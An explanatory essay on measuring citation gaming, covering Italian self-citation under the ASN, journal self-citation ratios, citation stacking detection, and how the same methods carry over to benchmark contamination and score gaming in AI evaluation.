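Among the controls, how many of their own papers professors can cite matters most. Other things being equal, a professor at the upper quartile on this measure makes 2.6 times as many self-citations per paper as one at the lower quartile. The same comparison gives 18% fewer self-citations for professors who spread their work over more subjects and about 6% fewer for those with more co-authors. Since the professors in the study also published more after the reform, a good part of the raw increase in self-citations probably came from having more papers to cite rather than from padding.

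The model also includes a smooth curve for the calendar year, which should absorb gradual changes such as the growth of reference lists by about 1.8% a year worldwide. Over five years, that growth alone would raise self-citations per paper by about 9%, almost as much as the 9.5% effect. With the curve included, the 9.5% is better understood as a jump in 2013 than as a difference between two five-year averages. When Abramo and colleagues dropped the curve and estimated each year separately, they still saw a notable jump in 2013.

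This date fits the incentive explanation better than the country figures do, because Italy's self-citation rate had already begun to diverge in 2010. The date is early given how long papers take to publish, but researchers can add a few references in very little time while revising a paper.

The effect on the average professor was small. A 9.5% increase from 1.74 self-citations per paper adds about one self-citation every six papers.

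### Did people with more to gain respond more?

Abramo and colleagues left out all the fields in which the ASN ignored citations. The ministry's list of academics, which they used, has about 22,000 people in those fields. Many of them publish books or articles that the Web of Science does not cover, but the rest would have been an obvious comparison group. Without such a group, a change in 2013 that affected either all Italian professors or the database would look like an effect of the ASN.

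They did, however, divide the professors by what each could still gain after the first ASN round. In the table, "accredited" means that the professor had passed that round and could apply for the next rank.

| Status after the first round | Share of sample | Earlier self-citation, relative to full professors | Increase after 2012 | What more citations could still bring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant or associate, not accredited | 43.9% | 11.6% lower | 15.0% | Promotion |
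| Full professor | 37.7% | – | 9.9% | A seat on an ASN committee |
| Assistant, accredited | 6.2% | 13.1% higher | 4.2% | A later promotion to full professor |
| Associate, accredited | 12.2% | 10.1% higher | 3.3% | Nothing from the ASN |

Professors who still had to pass the ASN increased their self-citations most, by 15%, and associate professors who no longer needed it increased theirs least, by 3.3%. If the 3.3% reflects only changes that affected everyone in 2013, it can serve as the comparison in a difference-in-differences estimate. Dividing 1.150 by 1.033 gives 1.113, so the incentive would have raised the self-citations of professors without accreditation by about 11%. The effect on people who wanted a promotion could be larger, because the group without accreditation also includes professors who never applied.

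The two middle groups fit the incentives less well. An accredited assistant professor could now become an associate professor but had to pass again to become a full professor, so she still had a good reason to collect citations. A full professor could gain only the chance to sit on a committee, whose members the ministry drew at random from those above all three thresholds. Yet full professors increased their self-citations more than twice as much as accredited assistants did. The 95% confidence intervals, 7.2% to 12.7% for full professors and 0.4% to 8.2% for accredited assistants, overlap only slightly. Abramo and colleagues had predicted that full professors would respond less than people still seeking promotion, but they responded less only than the largest group, not the accredited assistants.

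Co-authorship may explain some of this, because full professors often lead research groups and write with junior colleagues who need citations. If a junior colleague adds a reference to an earlier paper they wrote together, the full professor's count goes up too, whether or not she cares about it. The national assessment of universities may also have put pressure on everyone.

The incentive may not explain why self-citations increased more in some groups than in others. The increases were larger in groups whose members had cited themselves less before the reform. Some of this would happen without any reform, because the groups depend on the result of the first round, which depended partly on self-citations. For example, a professor who spent 2009 to 2012 on a series of closely connected papers, each citing the previous ones, would have had a better chance of passing in 2012, and would probably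 have gone back to her usual habits afterwards. Professors who had cited themselves unusually little in those years would have been more likely to fail, and then to cite themselves more.

This is regression to the mean, and the model does not rule it out. One could test for it in older data by pretending there was a reform in 2005, sorting professors by whether they would have passed at that point, and measuring how far the groups converge without a real reform. Until someone does this, the 11% is best treated as an upper estimate of the difference the incentive made between those two groups.

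### The most-cited scientists

Ciavarella and D'Antuono's objection that Italy's leading scientists show no special self-citation problem is based on a longer analysis, *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* (2019). The two engineers took a list of 106,368 highly cited scientists, including 2,303 Italians, and divided each scientist's self-citations in 2017 by citations from others. The most common ratios among the Italians were between 0.1 and 0.2, as in France, Germany and Japan.

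This result is compatible with an increase as large as the one Abramo and colleagues found. These scientists had little to fear from the thresholds, but even if they had responded as much as the average professor, the comparison would hardly have shown it. An Italian scientist with one self-citation for every seven citations from others has a ratio of 0.143. With 9.5% more self-citations, her ratio would be 0.156, which falls in the same bar of a chart whose bars are 0.1 wide. D'Antuono and Ciavarella's comparison of 2017 with 1996–2017 also does not follow the same people before and after the reform, since the longer period includes years after it and the two lists have different members.

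Their figures look less reassuring for Italy at the extreme end. In 2017, 48 of the Italians, or 2.08%, had at least as many self-citations as citations from others. In the five other countries they examined, the share ranged from 0.21% in the United States to 0.56% in Japan. D'Antuono and Ciavarella say they don't know whether the Italian excess is statistically significant. But Japan's rate would give only 13 such Italians, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. The 48 were, on average, 84% of the way down the Italian ranking, among the less cited members of the elite. This fits Seeber and colleagues' finding that less-cited scientists responded more.

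Calling the 48 scientists cheats would still be rash, because the list counts citations by co-authors as self-citations. The 48 presumably include the Italian scientist whose apparent self-citation rate of 92% came mostly from a co-author.

### A clear average and hardly any suspects

Abramo and colleagues also looked for individuals with abnormal increases. They had before-and-after figures for 14,259 professors; the other 778 had no self-citations before the reform. Self-citations per paper rose a lot for some professors and fell a lot for others. Apart from one extreme case, the largest fall was 6 self-citations per paper. They found 22 professors who were at least as far above the average change as the professor with that fall was below it.

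To be one of the 22 outliers, a professor had to add more than six and a half self-citations to her average paper, when professors had typically made about 1.2 before the rule change. Someone who added three needless self-citations to every paper would have more than tripled the typical number and still not have been an outlier. The small number of outliers shows that very large increases were rare, but it is weak evidence of how many people padded moderately.

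A lower threshold would flag more professors who padded their self-citations, but also many more who did not. The average change was 0.25 self-citations per paper, with a standard deviation, which measures how much professors differed from one another, of 1.11. These differences largely cancel out across 14,259 professors, leaving a margin of error of about 0.02, so the group's increase is clear. But a change of 0.25 for a single professor is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

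Suppose an investigator flagged every professor who had added two or more self-citations per paper. If the changes followed a bell curve with this spread, about 510 professors would be flagged even if the average change were zero. With the actual average, about 820 would be. Roughly six in ten of those flagged would therefore have been flagged without any reform, and the investigator could not tell from the figures which ones they were.

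It is hard to tell how many professors responded. Abramo and colleagues conclude that the response was not widespread because 41.1% of professors did not increase their self-citations. But in a bell curve with the same average and spread as the observed changes, 41% of the changes would be zero or negative even if every professor had responded by the same small amount. The real distribution is more lopsided, so the close match is partly luck. Still, we can't conclude from the 41.1% that two in five professors ignored the incentive.

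Comparing professors with one another instead of with their own past doesn't help much to detect gaming. Even when two professors have the same field, rank, output and other measured circumstances, their personal tendencies differ enough that one typically self-cites 81% more than the other, compared with a 9.5% effect from the reform. Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière found that researchers who devote a large share of their references to their own work are cited more by other people, even after allowing for discipline and number of papers, so a list of heavy self-citers would include many influential scientists.

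If nobody can identify who padded, any remedy has to apply to everyone. Seeber and colleagues recommend leaving self-citations out of the counts and giving less weight to repeated citations from the same author, which would also discourage citation exchanges. Abramo and colleagues object that excluding self-citations would punish honest specialists, because it would discard about ten previously unquestioned self-citations for every extra one that might be illegitimate. They would rather rely on editors and reviewers to prevent padding. But an editor sees one paper at a time and is unlikely to notice an average excess of one self-citation in six papers.

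## Comparing a journal's counted and uncounted self-citations

Editors may overlook padded references, and some have a reason to want them, because references to an editor's own journal can raise its impact factor. Only citations to papers from the previous two years count, so an editor gains nothing from extra citations to older ones. A journal's self-citations to older papers can therefore serve as the comparison group, without the need to find another journal or country unaffected by the incentive. Padding should raise self-citation of recent papers more than self-citation of older papers.

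Chorus and Waltman (2016), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Impact Factor Biased Journal Self-Citations*, built a measure on this idea. They call it IFBSCP, for "impact factor biased self-citation practices". For a journal in year $y$,

$$\text{IFBSCP}_y = \frac{(S_{y-1}+S_{y-2})\,/\,(C_{y-1}+C_{y-2})}{(S_{y-3}+\dots+S_{y-7})\,/\,(C_{y-3}+\dots+C_{y-7})}$$

where $C_{y-1}$ is the number of citations that papers from year $y$, in any journal, give to the papers this journal published one year earlier, and $S_{y-1}$ is the number of those citations that come from the journal itself. The top of the fraction is the journal's self-citation rate for the two years that count toward the impact factor. The bottom is its self-citation rate for the five years before them.

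Suppose a journal published 200 articles in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 those articles receive 500 citations, 70 of them from the journal itself, so the impact factor is 2.5 and the self-citation rate for the counted years is 14%. The journal's articles from 2018 to 2022 receive 1,500 citations, 150 of them from the journal itself, a rate of 10%. The IFBSCP is 14/10, or 1.4.

Now suppose the editor gets authors to add 60 references to the journal's papers from 2023 and 2024. The impact factor rises to 2.8. The self-citation rate for the counted years rises to 23.2% (130 out of 560), while the rate for the older papers stays at 10%, so the IFBSCP rises to 2.3. Over all seven years, the self-citation rate rises only from 11% to 13.6%, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation.

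The ratio also avoids a problem that complicated the Italian figures. A journal that publishes more papers will cite itself more, but citations to its older and recent papers will rise by about the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The effects of longer reference lists, or of a narrow subject that few other journals cover, cancel in the same way.

### A rise after 2004

Chorus and Waltman calculated the ratio for journals in the sciences and social sciences from 1987 to 2015, leaving out any journal that cited its own papers from the past seven years fewer than 50 times.

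| Year | Journals | Mean IFBSCP | Share above 1.5 | Share above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1,520 | 1.47 | 34.4% | 2.3% |
| 1995 | 1,851 | 1.44 | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 2,686 | 1.41 | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 3,590 | 1.57 | 40.3% | 4.1% |
| 2015 | 4,767 | 1.68 | 44.6% | 5.6% |

In every year, about 80% or more of the journals had a ratio above 1, and there are good reasons for this other than gaming. Someone who reads an interesting paper and tests its method on new data will often submit the result to the same journal. An author may notice from her finished reference list that one journal has recently published several papers on her topic, and send her paper there. New ideas also tend to circulate among the readers of the journal that published them before other communities pick them up. Heneberg (2016), in *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking*, studied 60 journals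 in three research areas and found that journals' self-citations generally arrive faster than citations from elsewhere.

Nobody can calculate from first principles how high these habits should push the ratio, but its mean stayed between 1.38 and 1.48 for eighteen years. Honest habits, plus whatever gaming already existed, therefore apparently produce a ratio of about 1.4. The later departure from that value is better evidence of gaming than crossing any fixed threshold, since a journal with a ratio of 2 may simply have an unusually loyal readership. This inference assumes that, apart from any padding, the head start of self-citations over outside citations stayed the same after 2004, an assumption much like parallel trends in difference-in-differences.

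The addition of new journals can hardly explain the whole rise, even if they had higher ratios from the start. If the 2,686 journals of 2004 had all stayed in the data with an average of 1.41, the 2,081 added by 2015 would have needed an average of about 2.03 to produce the 2015 mean. The number of journals also grew by more than three quarters between 1987 and 2004, and the mean did not rise.

The cause of the increase is harder to establish. Chorus and Waltman point out that interest in the impact factor, measured by how many papers mention it in their titles, had been growing since the late 1990s, and that the ratio followed "allowing for a delay of a few years". This is a loose match. Italy's criteria were introduced on a known date, but a gradual trend with a flexible delay would fit almost anything else that spread in those years, such as electronic publishing. Chorus and Waltman admit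 that honest citing habits may have changed too. They also note that life-science journals, which publish the most editorials about the impact factor, have the highest ratios. But a difference between fields is weak evidence, for the same reason that a high ratio is weak evidence against a single journal.

Journals in the arts and humanities would have been a better comparison group because they had no impact factor at the time, though Chorus and Waltman excluded them for that reason. If the ratio had risen there as well, the impact factor could not have been the main cause. Many of these journals might have had too few self-citations to measure, but pooling them would have helped. Clarivate has since given them impact factors, although it does not rank journals in subject categories that belong only to the arts and humanities. Someone could now check whether their ratio has started to rise.

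Even if padding caused the whole increase, the average journal did not gain much from it. The invented journal above would need only 17 extra self-citations to go from 1.4 to 1.68, and its impact factor would rise from 2.5 to just under 2.6. But the share of journals above 3 more than doubled, so some must have gained a good deal more.

### Checking the ratio against a survey

The evidence so far comes from citation counts, which can't show why anyone added a reference. For that, Chorus and Waltman turned to a survey of researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business that Wilhite and Fong published in Science in 2012. It covered coerced citation, in which an editor asks for more references to their own journal without saying that the paper lacks anything or naming work it should discuss. About a fifth of the respondents had experienced this, and more than half said they added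 references to a journal before submitting a paper to it.

Respondents named 175 journals. Chorus and Waltman kept the 64 that had at least two reports against them and enough citation data. They used each journal's ratio for 2011, because editors may have changed their behaviour once the survey came out.

| Group | Mean IFBSCP | Median | Share at or above 2.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 581 social science journals | 1.54 | 1.39 | 10% |
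| 64 journals with two or more reports | 1.93 | 1.81 | 34% |
| The 10 of these with the most reports per paper | 2.28 | 2.14 | 50% |

The named journals clearly have higher ratios, and the survey is independent evidence because respondents described their own dealings with editors. But a cutoff of 2.23 for identifying coercive journals would miss two thirds of the 64 that respondents named at least twice. Assuming that the 64 are all among the 581, about 58 journals reach the cutoff, including 22 of the 64. The other 36 may not be coercive, or their authors may not have answered the survey.

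Among the 64 journals, the correlation between the ratio and the number of reports per paper was only 0.19. With so few journals, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance. Two of the ten journals with the most reports per paper scored below the median for the social sciences. The ratio helps to separate the named journals from the rest, but it is a weak guide to which of them coerced authors most. This may be partly because the report counts are small, so that a third complaint against a journal with two raises its rate by half.

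The ratio for a single journal also depends on which older papers serve as the comparison. When Chorus and Waltman used two uncounted years instead of five, the ranking of journals stayed broadly similar. But for one journal in ten, the five-year ratio was at least 51% higher than the two-year ratio. They recommend the measure only for a "first diagnosis", followed by a closer look at each journal, and the survey results support that use.

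### Suppressing the worst cases

Clarivate has withheld impact factors from journals with distorted citation patterns since 2005. Until 2020 it looked for extreme outliers in self-citation. It now compares each journal with others in its subject, and it considers the references a journal gives as well as the citations it receives. It tells publishers about a suppression before the annual release, and they can appeal, but only with data.

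The criteria are public, but Clarivate withholds the exact thresholds "to prevent gaming" (*A Refresher Course on JCR Journal Suppression Policies*). However, it also publishes figures for the journals it suppresses, so the thresholds can't be completely secret. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists sixteen journals suppressed for self-citation, and self-citations made up between 49% and 92% of their counted citations. At 49%, self-citations nearly double the impact factor, and at 92% they multiply it by more than twelve. An editor could reasonably guess from this range that 30% is safe. The invented journal, with 23%, would be unlikely to be suppressed.

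Clarivate suppressed 33 journals in 2020, 10 in 2021 and 3 in 2022 (Retraction Watch, 2024), then 4 in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 20 in 2025. Nandita Quaderi, editor-in-chief of Clarivate's Web of Science, told Zhang Nan (2026) of China Science Daily that the number for 2026 is eight. That is about one in 2,800 of the 22,643 journals in the release (Clarivate, *Advancing transparency and responsible journal evaluation*, 2026).

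These numbers are a poor guide to how much gaming there is. The peak in 2020 coincided with the new method, and the rise in 2024 partly reflects 7,200 journals Clarivate had added to its rankings. A fall could mean that editors have become more honest, that they stay just below the suspected threshold, or that they now get their citations elsewhere.

### Getting citations from a partner

Suppose the editor of the invented journal arranges for another journal to supply the 60 citations instead of getting them from her own authors. This is citation stacking, and it raises the impact factor as much as the self-citations did. The table compares it with other ways of getting those citations.

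| Source of 60 extra citations to papers from 2023–2024 | Impact factor | Self-citation rate over seven years | IFBSCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 11.0% | 1.40 |
| The journal itself | 2.8 | 13.6% | 2.32 |
| The journal itself, plus 118 self-citations to older papers | 2.8 | 18.3% | 1.40 |
| One partner journal | 2.8 | 10.7% | 1.25 |
| Sellers who publish in many journals | 2.8 | 10.7% | 1.25 |

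An editor who knows about the IFBSCP can bring it back to normal by also adding self-citations to papers from the uncounted years, but this takes a lot of references and makes the ordinary self-citation rate much more conspicuous. Stacking with another journal avoids this problem because both measures fall, so the journal looks cleaner than it did before it started to cheat. A falling self-citation rate after a crackdown is therefore not enough to show that gaming has declined. If both journals were in the same country, that country's inwardness would still rise, but it wouldn't if the partner journal were abroad.

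Stacking became widely known soon after 2010. In a case from 2011, two papers in other journals cited one journal so often that they raised its impact factor by 25%. The Scholarly Kitchen (2018) dates the first identified "citation cartel", among four biomedical journals, to 2012, and a Brazilian scheme drew wide attention in 2013. Clarivate now checks how much of a journal's impact factor comes from a single donor (the journal supplying the citations) and how heavily those citations favour the counted years. In one pair on its 2025 list, the donor supplied 17% of the recipient's counted citations, and 87% of the donor's citations to the recipient were to papers from the two counted years. Clarivate suppressed both journals.

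A donor's share of 17% is much lower than the 49% at the bottom of the self-citation list. The difference seems reasonable, because a journal has many honest reasons to cite itself and fewer to depend on one other journal. New journals are exempt because all their papers are recent.

Clarivate also no longer counts citations to or from retracted papers. This would limit schemes like the one from 2011, whose two papers were later retracted, but only if the papers are retracted before the end of the year in question.

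### Finding groups of journals

Journals in the same field naturally cite one another a lot, so a search for tightly connected groups mostly finds fields. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, tried three standard methods of that kind, and none of them picked out a single group that Clarivate had suspended. Their own method, CIDRE, first estimates how many citations one journal would normally give another:

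$$\lambda_{ij} = \frac{s_i}{S_A}\times\frac{s_j}{S_B}\times\Lambda_{AB}$$

Journal $i$ is in field $A$ and journal $j$ is in field $B$. The first fraction is journal $i$'s share of all the citations that field $A$ gives, the second is journal $j$'s share of all the citations that field $B$ receives, and $\Lambda_{AB}$ is the number of citations from field $A$ to field $B$. If the shares are 2% and 3% and field $A$ cites field $B$ 50,000 times, the expected number of citations from $i$ to $j$ is 30.

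CIDRE keeps a link between two journals only if the number of citations is too far above the expected number to be a plausible accident, and if more than half of the citations go to papers from the two counted years. The second condition uses the same idea as the IFBSCP. CIDRE then discards every journal that neither gives nor receives at least 15% of its citations through such links with the remaining journals. It repeats this until no more journals drop out, then treats the remaining connected groups as suspects.

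Among 48,821 journals, CIDRE found 184 suspicious groups between 2010 and 2019. These included 12 of the 22 groups that Clarivate had suspended for stacking, ten of them earlier than Clarivate had reported them. CIDRE detected none of the 12 again more than a year after their suspension. Suspending journals may well work, unless they switched to something CIDRE can't detect.

This check is less independent than the survey. Clarivate also works from citation counts, and Kojaku and colleagues chose the 15% threshold because every recipient that Clarivate had suspended got at least that share from its donors. Agreement between the two lists shows that CIDRE can reproduce many of Clarivate's decisions, but not that the journals on either list cheated.

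Some of the other groups plainly have innocent explanations. One literary journal prints an annual bibliography, and the 2015 edition, with 40 pages of references out of 42, accounts for more than half of the impact factors of seven other journals. In another group, two crystallography journals cited a single paper in a third journal 594 times. The paper describes widely used software, and the two journals require authors who use it to cite the paper.

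A group of surgery journals is harder to judge. Two of them require case reports to cite a set of reporting guidelines published in the *International Journal of Surgery*. In 2019 the guideline paper got 483 citations from these two journals, and without those citations the impact factor of the *International Journal of Surgery* would have been 20% lower. The paper's author was an editor of that journal and of one of the two citing journals. Citations to a new version of the guidelines also began to count toward the impact factor just as citations to the old version stopped counting. But guidelines need updating, and it is fairly common to ask authors to cite the ones they follow, so the citation data would look the same whether or not anyone had the impact factor in mind.

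### A large donor goes unnoticed

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran CIDRE on newer, freely available data containing 1.96 billion citations. CIDRE detected none of the 15 journal pairs that Clarivate had named for stacking between 2018 and 2023.

Missing data explain some of the failures. Some publishers do not release their reference lists, and several of the donors are among their journals. But CIDRE also missed pairs with good data, such as the large journal *Optik* and the small *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics*. Of *Optik*'s citations to the smaller journal, 99.5% went to the two counted years, and suspicious links supplied 83% of the citations the smaller journal received. But suspicious citations were only 5.7% of all the citations *Optik* gave, so CIDRE discarded *Optik* and then the Ukrainian journal, which no longer had a partner.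 Lowering the threshold for donors did not help, because large journals then joined unrelated pairs into groups, the largest of which had 3,056 members at the lowest setting.

Mohasel Arjomandi's solution is to stop searching for groups and check only whether a journal receives too many suspicious citations. To test this fairly, he left out the two cases that had given him the idea. The rule flagged 10 of the 28 other journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking (36%) and 7% of unlisted journals of similar size.

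That is an improvement, but the rule also flagged about 1,000 journals, 3.4% of those he considered, and only about one in a hundred of these was on Clarivate's stacking list. To learn more about the rest, he looked for other warning signs in 196 flagged pairs and 196 similar pairs. He found at least one sign in 28% of the flagged pairs and 6% of the others. The most common sign was that both journals had the same publisher, which overlapping subjects could explain as easily as an arrangement could.

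He also tested the rule on new cases, saving the list of flagged journals before he opened Clarivate's lists for the next two years. Six journals in his data were newly listed for stacking, and the rule had flagged one of them. Chance alone would produce a hit about 13% of the time, so this doesn't yet show whether the rule works. Still, it is a good way to test a detector, because nobody can adjust the rule to fit results they haven't seen.

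The suspicious citations were spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few with very long reference lists. A typical paper in a flagged donor journal cited the recipient about twice, compared with 1.3 times in the similar pairs, and its title had less in common with the titles of the papers it cited. One or two doubtful references per paper is about as many as a reviewer or editor could request without provoking a dispute.

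### Pressure from reviewers and purchased citations

Reviewers can also pressure authors to cite a particular researcher rather than a journal. *Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations against a computer scientist at a Chinese university who has published more than 440 articles in ten years. According to the economist María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, he and his co-authors passed review assignments to one another and then insisted that the authors under review cite the group's work. He categorically denies any coordination or pressure.

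If the allegations are true, strangers added these references to get their papers published. Their citations count as outside citations, so they lower the beneficiary's self-citation rate while raising his total and possibly his h-index. Leaving self-citations out of the counts, as Seeber and colleagues recommend, would not remove any of them. A search for pairs of journals would not find them either, because the strangers may publish anywhere.

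Purchased citations have the same effect. If a seller spreads them over many journals and authors, no single journal or author stands out as their source, and the buyer's record looks like that of a scientist whose work has found new readers. One could compare the wording of the citing and cited papers, as Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière did for self-citations, but a careful seller would place the citations in papers on a related topic, where similar wording is to be expected.

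Evidence from outside the citation network is more promising in such cases. Oviedo García based her case on the editors' names that some publishers print with each article. An investigator can compare the name of the editor who handled a paper with the names of the people whose work the paper cites.

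## What could play the part of self-citations in a benchmark score

Most of the citation studies first split a total into two parts, such as Italy's domestic and foreign citations. Researchers could not tell which self-citations were meant to inflate the total, but they knew which part to check for gaming.

The studies also relied on four things: a date when the reward changed, a comparison group that depended less on the reward, a baseline steady enough to show a departure, and enough observations to separate a small shift from chance. Few had all four. Chorus and Waltman had no date when the reward changed for their journals, and the comparison of eleven countries had only one reform to study. Benchmark scores meet almost all of these conditions less well than the citation data did.

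### Where benchmark scores fall short

A score of 70% doesn't show which correct answers a model owes to gaming. A list of the test questions in its training data would come closest to showing this. But according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, most models have no public statistics on this overlap, and outsiders can't measure it without the training data.

Even such a list would not identify the gamed points. Suppose that 100 questions leaked, and the model answers 80 of them correctly but would have answered 60 correctly without the leak. The leak accounts for 20 of the correct answers, but nobody can tell which 20. Self-citations are ambiguous in the same way, but their number sets an upper limit on padding, since a professor with five self-citations can't have padded more than five. An outsider can't get a similar limit on gaming from a benchmark score.

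Italy introduced its thresholds by decree, so the change in incentives has a date. AI developers have advertised benchmark scores for years, and no comparable event made them start to care about those scores. A contract or subsidy that depended on a score might provide a date, but only for the developers who wanted that contract or subsidy.

Large developers that are indifferent to their scores are also hard to find. Chorus and Waltman had a similar problem with journals, so they used self-citations that don't count toward the impact factor as the comparison. The counterpart in AI would be tests whose results bring the developer little or no benefit.

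The journals' ratio stayed near 1.4 for eighteen years before it rose. Few benchmarks remain informative for that long, because most become too easy within years or even months, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimated that the best models improved each year by about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When honest scores rise this fast, a jump in a score is much weaker evidence of gaming than a jump in a country's self-citation rate.

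Ho and colleagues' data contain 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The data provide less evidence than these counts suggest, because incentives act on developers rather than on models, and Ho and colleagues list only eight leading developers. If one of the eight came under a new incentive, a permutation test like the one for Italy could not give a p-value below 1/8.

### Gaps between scores that should agree

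A single benchmark score can't be split into honest and gamed points, so an investigator has to compare two scores that should agree and treat any difference as suspect. Several scores could serve as the second one, but each can differ from the first for innocent reasons.

One candidate is the score on a fresh test. A model that has memorised public questions should do worse on new ones. But the new questions may also be slightly harder or less natural. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the gap between public questions and reworded versions of them as

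$$\Delta = \tau + b$$

where $\tau$ is the part due to earlier exposure and $b$ is the gap that rewording alone would cause. The ordinary gap can be large. For HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, Opoku and Banahene cite a gap of about 21 points in uncontaminated models.

Researchers cannot observe $b$, the ordinary gap, on a public benchmark, so they estimate it from private questions that no model has seen, each with its own rewordings. They must assume a limit on how much this gap differs between the two sets. Suppose a model scores 6 points higher on the public questions than on their rewordings, and 2 points higher on the private questions than on theirs. If the ordinary gap differs by at most one point between the sets, it is between 1 and 3 points on the public questions, so exposure accounts for between 3 and 5 of the 6 points, before allowing for sampling error.

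The gap can also be too small. Opoku and Banahene trained four models on a hundred questions from GSM8K, the public set of mathematics problems. The models gained 25 points on those questions, compared with questions that had not leaked, but they also gained 19 points on rewordings that were not in the training data. Comparing the two versions would have shown only the 6-point difference. Opoku and Banahene estimate that this comparison would miss 76% of the effect, but the figure is quite uncertain, with an interval from 50% to 113%.

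A model can't have memorised the answer to a completely new question, so new questions should reveal more of the effect. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of second test by what they expose. Reworded questions expose a model that has memorised the wording. New questions of the same kind also expose a model that has memorised the underlying problems. A different benchmark for the same ability, such as MathQA in place of GSM8K, exposes gains tied to the overall style of the original.

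This last kind of comparison comes closest to measuring benchmark-specific gain, which does not carry over to other tests. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this gain the least severe kind of contamination and warn that even small differences between benchmarks can affect scores. A second test that differs more from the first can reveal more kinds of gaming, but a gap between the scores will also have more innocent explanations.

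Another candidate is the gap between the score a developer reports and the score an independent evaluator gets. This can expose false reporting or an unusually favourable set-up, but not contamination, which raises both scores. A gap can also arise because honest set-ups differ. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists better prompts, stronger tools and updated graders among the things that raise scores without memorisation, and notes OpenAI's warning that a live model may not score the same as it did at launch.

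Independent evaluators often don't know which test conditions they would have to reproduce. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), only 13% of the documents examined state the elicitation budget, the effort put into getting the best answers out of a model. That figure is rough, because the two outside coders often disagreed about how to classify a document. If the budget is unknown, a gap of a few points between the developer's score and an independent one may only mean that the developer gave its model more attempts or more computing time.

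The third candidate is the gap between a model's scores on tests that its developer advertises and on tests that it doesn't. This is most like the comparison of a journal's counted and uncounted self-citations. A developer has little reason to game a test whose result nobody will see. But it has good reason to advertise the tests that suit its models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended the other way. This looks like ordinary specialisation, which is useful to a customer who wants to repair software.

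Luck can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer runs a model on ten equally difficult benchmarks, and its scores scatter around its true level with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer publishes only the best five scores, they will average 4.4 points higher than the other five. The published results are misleading even though the developer did not train for any of the tests.

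### Training for a type of task

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using its questions. For example, they may include many multiple-choice questions in the training data, or choose the data that led to the best benchmark results in trial runs. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and say it is "not a malpractice".

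They compared 56 models, allowing for the computing power used to train each one. Models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. They chose this date because developers' technical reports had begun to mention such practices around then, so it marks a change in training rather than in incentives.

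Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage vanished. When the researchers gave this training only to older models, those models gained a similar advantage over their untrained versions, which disappeared after both groups received further training.

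Memorised answers probably don't explain all of this. On two other benchmarks, newer models showed no clear advantage until the researchers changed the format to multiple choice. The questions stayed the same, so the newer models were probably better at answering multiple-choice questions.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found something similar for models that developers had trained further to solve mathematics problems. These models' reported scores averaged 27 points above that of the model they all started from. Wang and Heckel gave every model practice on the type of test, first with one solved example and then with unsolved benchmark questions, on which they rewarded a model for giving its most frequent answer. After this practice the gap nearly disappeared, although one exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which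 had learned from a stronger model and kept its lead.

Whether training for a type of task is gaming depends on what the test is meant to measure. A customer buys the model as it is, not an older model that has been given 600,000 practice problems. If she wants help with mathematics, training that made the model better at mathematics improved the product, but training that mainly taught it the multiple-choice format raised the score and did little else for her. Giving every model the same practice removes both kinds of gain, so the method can show that preparation explains a lead but not whether the leading model is more useful.

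A test in another format might reveal this kind of preparation, but fresh questions in the same format would not. So the size of a benchmark-specific gain depends on which other tests an investigator counts as measuring the same ability.

### Subtracting a second test and a second laboratory

A simple model shows what these comparisons can and can't remove. For one laboratory's model on one test, let

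$$Y = A + G + E$$

where $Y$ is the score, $A$ is the score that the model's general ability would earn on this test, $G$ is the benchmark-specific gain and $E$ is noise. $A$ depends on the test as well as the model, since the same ability earns fewer points on a harder test.

With only the public test, a rise in $Y$ could come from any of the three terms. Now add a fresh test and subtract its rise from that of the public test. Writing $\Delta$ for the change between two dates, and leaving out the noise, one gets

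$$\Delta Y_{\text{public}} - \Delta Y_{\text{fresh}} = (\Delta A_{\text{public}} - \Delta A_{\text{fresh}}) + \Delta G_{\text{public}}$$

because a test that no model has seen should have no benchmark-specific gain of its own. If both tests respond equally to an improvement in ability, the bracket is zero and only the gain remains.

If they don't respond equally, a second laboratory may help. Subtracting its result removes the bracket as long as the bracket is the same for both laboratories. In other words, without any gaming, the gap between the two tests would have changed by the same amount at both. This is the parallel-trends assumption of difference-in-differences, applied to gaps instead of levels. In an invented example:

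| | Public test | Fresh test | Extra rise on the public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 50% → 70% | 48% → 60% | 8 points |
| Laboratory 2 | 50% → 62% | 48% → 58% | 2 points |

The estimate is 8 − 2 = 6 points. If laboratory 2 did not game the public test, its 2 points measure how much more responsive that test is, and laboratory 1's benchmark-specific gain is 6 points. If laboratory 2 gained its 2 points by gaming, the correct figure for laboratory 1 is 8. If both had gamed equally, the estimate would be zero. The method measures only how much more one laboratory gamed than another, which is a serious weakness because the main competitors have much the same incentives.

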